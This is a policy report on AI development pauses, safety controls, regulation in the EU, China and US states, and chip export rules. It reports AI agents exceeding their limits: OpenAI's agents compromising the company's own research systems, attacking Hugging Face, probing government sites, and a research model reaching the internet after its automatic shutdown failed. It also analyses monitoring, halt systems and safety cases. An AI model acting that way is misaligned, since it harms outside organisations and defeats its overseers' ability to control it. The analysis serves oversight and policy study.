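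High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, perhaps because agents are bad at it or because researchers prefer to do it themselves. If it is the researchers' preference, OpenAI could hand planning over to agents at any time without outside permission.

### The pauses

OpenAI's models escaped containment several times between June and September, including in the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows how the company responded.

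| | July and August | From 7 August | September and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents had compromised OpenAI's research systems | Early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | A research model reached the internet on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Astra work outside high-security environments | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
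| Length | Two weeks | No fixed end | Until 1 October |
| Who ordered it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Each piece of work had to move to a secure environment | OpenAI had to confirm the repair and test it with simulated attacks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI had also suspended staff access to a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests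 had missed.

OpenAI's security staff had been working on the July incident since 5 July, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company shut down the service it used for training only on 20 July, after it discovered that its own agents were involved. OpenAI dates the autumn pause from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. But OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the wider decision hours after the company disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September, which would mean the full pause lasted about six days.

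The timing also suggests that publicity played some part in the pause. Around the same time as OpenAI's disclosure, the outside evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this and gave the incident of 20 September as its reason for pausing. The incident and the publicity may both have mattered. Outsiders could not order the pause, but they could make it embarrassing for OpenAI to carry on.

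OpenAI's rules supported the August restrictions more firmly than Anthropic's policy supported withholding Mythos Preview. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI did not need the government's consent for any of this, and the administration's dislike of pauses did not stop it. OpenAI paused less than three weeks after 8 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not, as Axios reported.

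### What the pauses cost

The July shutdown reduced training. OpenAI reports that the compute it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams moved their work to the more secure environment. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for runs with Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

The restrictions of 7 August mainly moved compute to other models. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These percentages imply that the total fell by only around 2 percent. If Astra-class training had used 100 chips, it lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50, which is 17.2 percent of the 293 they had been using, so the total fell from 393 chips to 384. OpenAI concludes that under new restrictions,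 compute will naturally go to other uses. A rule that restricts one model may therefore change the direction of a company's research more than its pace.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September, about two weeks after announcing that it had slowed down. By then it had gone more than four months without a new record on Epoch AI's index, after setting one roughly every two months since mid-2025. The two-week pause may explain some of that gap but probably not most of it. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, less than seven weeks after the second pause ended. Nobody outside the company can calculate a delay for either model without knowing its original planned release date.

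A delay of this size would be too small to show up in the index anyway. At the usual pace, losing two weeks of progress would lower the score by about half a point, and losing eleven days would lower it by about 0.4 points, both well within a single score's margin of error. Despite the pauses, OpenAI also had a stronger model in reserve. On 8 September it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

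Rivals did not visibly slow down. After the August announcement, Anthropic said its own safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners early access, but neither was stopping. That autumn Anthropic released two new versions of Fable, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon within two weeks of the end of OpenAI's second pause. Rivals might still have moved even faster without these events, since they also spent time on safety work.

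The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors, so the same chips would produce about a sixth less output from those models. That loss would last as long as the monitoring does, unless OpenAI buys more chips or reduces the compute that monitoring needs.

### Why a long pause is different

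The pauses show that a leading developer can stop, but not that OpenAI would stop for a year. Both ended when the company had completed work it knew how to do. Engineers can isolate a network, test it and judge within weeks whether the isolation works. Nobody knows how long it would take to understand advanced models' behaviour well enough to trust them, so a manager could not give staff or investors an end date for a pause that depended on that understanding.

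Longer pauses also do more harm to a company's competitive position. If a company is level with its rival and stops for two weeks, it falls about half a point behind, which its customers are unlikely to notice. After six months it would be about seven points behind, more than the record jump that Fable 5.2 made in November, and customers and researchers would have had time to leave. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI described even its short pause as a competitive disadvantage and asked for common thresholds so that rivals would face the same requirements.

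OpenAI also had unusually direct reasons to pause in 2026. Its models had compromised its own systems, and the July incident had led to a Senate investigation, so continuing without repairs would have been bad for the company as well as for others. A longer pause might have to be justified by a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, such as the risk from a future model. The summer's events do not show how OpenAI's board would weigh such a danger against a year of lost progress.

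OpenAI said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems appear. Repeated short pauses could add up to a meaningful slowdown. If OpenAI lost eleven days every quarter and recovered none of the work, it would lose about 12 percent of its training time, and its yearly gain would fall from 14 points to a little over 12. The frontier would slow by less, since other companies would keep going.

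### The controls adopted afterwards

OpenAI changed its procedures more than its goals. On 28 September, during the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The company now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but it only aspires to full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

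The incident of 20 September shows why such documents need critical readers. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, which assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, as assumed, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), a rule OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. If this alert counted as serious, the rule failed within weeks of being announced.

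Two technical changes followed. In October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central halt system that covers every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down. Reinforcement learning cannot continue without output, because the model learns from its own attempts. The system would presumably not stop the earlier stage of training, which needs no such output because the model learns from existing text.

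The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop a job. Stopping it that quickly avoids the kind of delay that followed the failed shutdown in September, but does not help if staff misjudge an alert or hesitate to stop a valuable run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges these measures in three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The details in the table come from 日本時事新聞.

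| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters against misuse, and monitoring |
| External deployment | A wide range of users and their tasks | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

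The move from the first stage to the second matters most for automated research. In the first stage, OpenAI keeps models isolated during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In the second, it gives them access to its own code and systems and relies much more on alignment, which it acknowledges is a large change in risk. Before the move, it tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it. Outside testers examine only the most capable models, and only after the second stage, before public release.

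No outsider can trigger any of these controls. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the oversight committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure. Outsiders have mostly become involved after something went wrong, as when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote independent reports on the July incident. The employee-like access that Altman promised evaluators in September could let them see problems earlier, but they would still have to persuade OpenAI to act.

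OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, points out that the company has also worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

Control Room lets OpenAI's staff, and no one else, stop all of the company's research models from one place. This would make a regulator's order to halt them easier to carry out, because staff previously had to find and stop each job.

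## Law in Europe, China and the US states: which decisions need approval

Federal law lets American developers decide what to train, but they must also follow state laws and foreign laws where they sell. The European Union, China, California, New York and Illinois all have rules for AI developers. Of the five, only China requires approval before a company offers a model to the public, and none requires approval before training.

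### What the EU AI Act requires before release

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

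A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive during training. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. That decision determines which duties apply but does not affect whether training may continue.

The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties begin with the first stage of training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

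The Act states the duties in general terms. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which sets this timetable:

1. The developer completes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.
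2. It checks for risks throughout development and carries out a full assessment before release.
3. By the day of release, it gives the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable.
4. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version without delay.

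The AI Office may therefore get the full report three weeks after the model goes on sale, and the company does not have to wait for a reply. Under the voluntary US framework, officials can get the model itself up to 30 days before the first outside partners do. The Commission has much stronger legal powers than the US government, but it may see less before release.

### Whether the Act covers testing and internal use

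The Act is less clear about models that a company has not released. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. During testing in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed European Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could enforce it once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements.

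Scannell's reading fits the text better. Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act can regulate, but this phrase most naturally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an escape.

The Commission may have a better argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that sells a model in the EU must have assessed its risks during development as well as after release. The Commission could therefore fine a company for assessing a model's risks badly before selling it, without claiming any power over the test itself. This would not work for a model the company never sells, so a developer might stay outside the Act by keeping its most dangerous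 model to itself.

Routine internal use is a separate question, because a model that staff use every day is no longer just in testing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the question open but finds good grounds for applying the Act. The argument has three main steps:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union".
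2. When a company builds its general-purpose model into such a system, the Act treats the model as being on the market.
3. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but the Act distinguishes this from research aimed at products.

Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to show where the line might fall. Under that law, scientific research means controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production counts as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but agents that improve a company's training methods would not.

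On this reading, OpenAI's automated research programme looks like product research. But OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United States, and an agent that works for staff in San Francisco is not obviously in use "in the Union". The Commission's guidance is also narrower than Pistillo's reading. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. That might cover agents that maintain the software behind a chatbot sold in France, but perhaps not agents that only help design the next model. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

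### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that it can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses, or that withholds information or access to a model, risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

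The Commission can use this to remove a model from the European market, but not quickly. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply with the US order.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents, because it found the documents they had volunteered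 insufficient. Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reports that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

The AI Office and its outside evaluators have also had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. After an agent attacked another company, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Code of Practice requires developers to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI made that discovery on 20 July, so its report would have been due by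 25 July if the duty applied to a model in testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to large frontier developers and rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

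California's SB 53 explicitly covers the internal use of frontier models, while European law leaves unclear whether it covers this stage. SB 53, which Pistillo quotes, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. It defines catastrophic as around 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The duty applies even if the model is never released to the public, but the developer does not need approval before its staff start using it.

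The state laws do not require approval for release either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that California and New York make companies disclose what their models can do but do not let regulators stop a release or demand particular safeguards. An Illinois auditor could report that a company had ignored its own framework but could not block a release.

The fines are small relative to developers' revenue. California's reach $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), and New York's reach the same amount for a first violation. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer it covers. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or $1 million about every 40 minutes.

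The EU's maximum fine would be about $390 million for OpenAI, or eleven days of revenue. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the same fixed share of turnover, so it also equals eleven days of revenue. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, which makes it lighter for a fast-growing developer. If revenue has doubled since then, the maximum is five or six days of current sales. A company might accept such a fine for a decision worth a month of sales. Losing access to the European market would cost much more, so the power to restrict or recall a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

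### China's approval before release

China is the clearest exception to the claim that developers can release models without permission. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, filing amounts to prior approval, because officials review the application and companies wait for a filing number before they launch.

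A developer applies through the regulator's local office, and the national office completes the filing. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, shows what the assessment involves. Developers must not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse under the standard. Prohibited content includes calls to overthrow the state, violence and discrimination. The standard mainly covers the content of a model's answers, so a model that is very good at finding flaws in software could still pass.

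In September and October 2026, 133 generative AI services completed China's national filing, more than two a day, and the total reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that only connect to a model already on file go through a simpler local registration, which 955 had completed by the end of October. Shanghai alone had registered 211 services by early August (TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026)). The national notice lists only successful applications, so it doesn't show how many the regulator refused or how long the others waited.

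No developer needs approval to start training. The rules affect training indirectly, because a company that expects to apply for approval later has to choose its data with the assessment in mind. But the measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a much stronger model and use it for its own research without filing anything.

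The need for approval has not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier. The filing system was in force throughout the period between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models. During that period, the best score outside the leading three rose almost as fast as the frontier. Chinese developers might have improved faster without the filing system, but the shortage of advanced chips makes its effect hard to isolate.

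Enforcement in 2026 has also focused on content. Mills reports penalties for apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material. A new version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, extends oversight to agents and open-source models.

Further legislation in China may cover earlier stages of AI development. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That life cycle includes training, but safety standards would not necessarily require developers to get permission. If the law did require approval before training, China would be the first of these jurisdictions to do so.

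### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Just Security's essay, written after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, argues that even the EU leaves the most important decision to companies. The AI Act requires them to reduce systemic risk, but neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how large the reduction must be or how to measure it. A company with less cautious leaders could release the same model.

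The Code of Practice largely supports this criticism. A developer that follows the Code defines its own levels of risk, explains them, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. Suppose two companies have identical models, and each estimates a 3 percent chance that its model will enable a major cyberattack. If one has set its limit at 1 percent and the other at 5 percent, their own rules require the first to hold its model back and allow the second to release.

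Martino Lena points out that, besides setting the limit, companies decide which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. In the example, a company could get its estimate below 1 percent by choosing an easier test. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices so that the AI Office could compare companies, but companies would still make the choices.

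In Europe, the company makes the first decision and the Commission can reverse it, usually after release. The Code requires a safety margin and methods that are at least state of the art, so the second company would have to justify its 5 percent limit. If the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can ask for safeguards or a recall. The criticism applies more fully to the American states, where regulators can punish a company for breaking its framework but cannot replace its judgement of what is safe with their own.

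Defenders of disclosure can reply that publishing a safety framework changes a company's decisions even if no regulator sets the limit. An executive who wants to rush a release has to break a written rule that employees, journalists and prosecutors can read. Before laws like SB 53, breaking that rule might only have embarrassed the company. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, and whistleblowers are protected.

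The reply is partly right, but a company can change its rules, as Anthropic did twice while SB 53 was in force. Disclosure makes it harder for companies to say one thing and do another, but it does less to make them cautious and could encourage vague promises that are hard to break. The EU's requests for information are better evidence that enforcement matters, because the AI Office demanded more when it found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate. It is not publicly known whether the answers led either company to change a model.

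### Evidence that a law delayed or changed a model

The best figures on delay come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research centre GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 percent in the UK (about 26).

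The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the difference of about 15 releases is a rough guide to what EU rules add. It probably overstates the AI Act's share. Euronews's (2026) report on the study notes that companies also blame European data protection and competition law, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. That was in April 2025, four months before the duties began, though Meta may have been preparing for them. GovAI also had to infer the likely reasons from public sources, and companies that dislike a law have an interest in blaming it.

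These delays affect who can use a model but not whether it exists. European law would affect the frontier itself if a company, to comply with the Act, changed how it trained the model it releases in every market. This is possible because the Act imposes duties during development, but the study of release dates could not detect it.

China offers better evidence that a law can change a model's behaviour, because a service that answers the prohibited questions fails the assessment. The assessment affects the direction of development more than its pace. Developers spend effort filtering data and training models to refuse, but there is no limit on how capable the model may become.

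The table compares the rules in the five jurisdictions.

| | Training | Internal use | Release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval; notify the Commission above 10^25 operations and assess risks | No approval; lawyers dispute whether the Act applies | No approval; report due by release, with up to 15 business days' grace | European Commission; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and power to restrict or recall |
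| California SB 53 | No approval | No approval; assess and manage catastrophic risk | No approval; follow a published framework and report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general; fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No approval | No approval | No approval; publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | State authorities; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
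| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | No approval | No approval | No approval; annual independent audits from 2028 | State authorities |
| China's interim measures | No approval; later assessment covers training data | No approval; outside the rules | Approval required for public services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China; can refuse the filing |

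## Kimi K3, chip controls and money: who controls what developers need

The law allows American developers to slow down, but doing so would achieve little if their followers then took the lead. Developers would also have less control over the pace than Sacks supposed if their chip suppliers, their investors and the towns that host them already set it. The best evidence about followers came from a Chinese model in July 2026.

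### Kimi K3 against the American models

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot published the weights eleven days later.

Sacks responded the next day by complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of releases, while the rest of the world would not follow its rules. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* presents his post as a reply to Anthropic, which had asked for a law allowing the government to block unsafe models. His July argument is hard to reconcile with the one he made in September. If Chinese developers are close enough to win the race while American companies wait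 for approval, they are also close enough to advance the frontier after Anthropic and OpenAI stop. Both arguments can hold only if the Chinese lag is long enough that a slowdown by the American companies would matter, but short enough that approval delays would be dangerous.

K3's results varied a great deal from test to test.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rated by users | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
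| Office work with large sets of files (rating) | 1,543 | Fable 5: 1,574 |
| Hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| Full control of a target program, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average for the best |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | 17 on average | 28.5 on average for the best |

The Decoder reports the coding and mathematics results, and the office-work ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The last two rows come from a joint test by the British and American government institutes for AI security, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's own choice of tests didn't put K3 in front either. On the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026),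 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The price advantage also depends on the work. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was 65 percent cheaper than Fable 5 but only 10 percent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the office-work test, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

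K3's open weights matter more here than its price, because nobody can switch the model off worldwide, as the US government got Fable 5 switched off within hours in June. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the two institutes' tests, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on the network. The network had no active defenders, so this does not prove that K3 could break into a well-protected company. It does show that if the leading developers slowed down and one like Moonshot took the lead, outsiders would lose some of the control they now have over release.

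### How many months behind

A lag in months is usually the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score in early March, so in July K3 was a little over four months behind. K3 was also 5.2 points below Fable 5, which is four and a half months of progress at the usual gain of 14 points a year.

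Most other estimates for 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14.

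Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagreed, writing that K3 had reduced the gap to "something approaching a matter of weeks". That fits front-end coding, where K3 had no lag, but not hard mathematics or cyberattacks. Even within a single field, the choice of test can reverse the result. A few weeks before K3 came out, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones. The government institutes switched off the American models' safeguards before testing them, which may explain some of the difference in results, since a model that refuses a task scores nothing on it.

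The lag probably grew in the autumn, because the American record rose from 162.5 in August to 174 in November. If no Chinese model had improved on K3 by mid-November, the best Chinese score was more than eight months old. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly writes that the lag could reach nine months under tighter American controls. Some of the apparent growth may come from Epoch AI's revision of its scores in October, and Chinese companies released new models in the meantime. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable range for late November.

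Catching up could take longer than the lag suggests, because the leaders gained their most recent points unusually fast. A follower moving at the older, slower pace would need more time to gain the same points. The time needed to catch up is the relevant measure for a slowdown, and it depends on whether Chinese developers could keep their pace without American help.

### What followers take from the leaders

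tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One part is homegrown and comes from domestic chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled or rented chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training tasks and the use of American models in research. Only the first part would certainly continue if American developers slowed.

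How K3 divides between the two is disputed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also said the company had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* replied that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to K3's own technical advances.

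Because of the June recall, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out. Copying its answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training but hardly the long first stage. Moonshot may have learned from earlier American models, which had been available for much longer. thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled" and judged it closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first, which is the pattern one would expect from copying.

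A delayed release by Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, is better evidence of dependence. Z.AI had planned to release its model GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, attributes the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, which developers use to copy other models' abilities. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic control one of the inputs their followers need and can slow them without any government's help. However, this evidence concerns one model and comes from one anonymous source, who also expected the new American chip rule to delay the release further.

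The dependence changes how soon a follower could take over. In November the companies outside the leading three were 13 to 17 points behind. Take a gap of 15 points and a pace of 12 points a year, which is roughly what those companies had managed since early 2025:

| Share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders | Pace without it | Time to gain 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points a year | 15 months |
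| A quarter | 9 points a year | 20 months |
| Half | 6 points a year | 30 months |

Nobody has measured the share, so the rows are illustrations. The longer times are also overestimates if the leaders keep selling their existing models during a halt, because followers could copy those models until they caught up. After that, followers would have to rely on their own work. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, concludes that pacing American developers would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too.

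*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes a different case against the fear of a takeover. By Parrack's figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes the American company's research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, this implies that research speed grows with the square root of compute. On that estimate, an American company that had used up its lead on safety work could still match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own chips.

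Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stayed divided. Even then, a company with a third of the American total would have three times as much compute as that project. Theft is a harder problem, because a foreign state that stole the weights or the training methods could erase the American lead overnight. Parrack doubts that the companies are on course to protect themselves against a state. His argument is about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. It does little to show that one company could safely slow down alone, since its American rivals have plenty of chips too.

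So followers would eventually take the lead if all three leaders stopped, but probably not for a year or more. That is enough time for a temporary slowdown, and the American government has been trying to lengthen the delay.

### The rule on chips in other countries

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers want, and the United States restricts their sale to China. US policy moved in both directions during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country, but let data centres that were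 otherwise following the rules carry on.

A Chinese developer that could not buy the chips could still get around the controls by renting them from a data centre abroad and using them over the internet. According to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, Moonshot was reportedly looking for such access in Europe in early November, and American law did not then restrict it.

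A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
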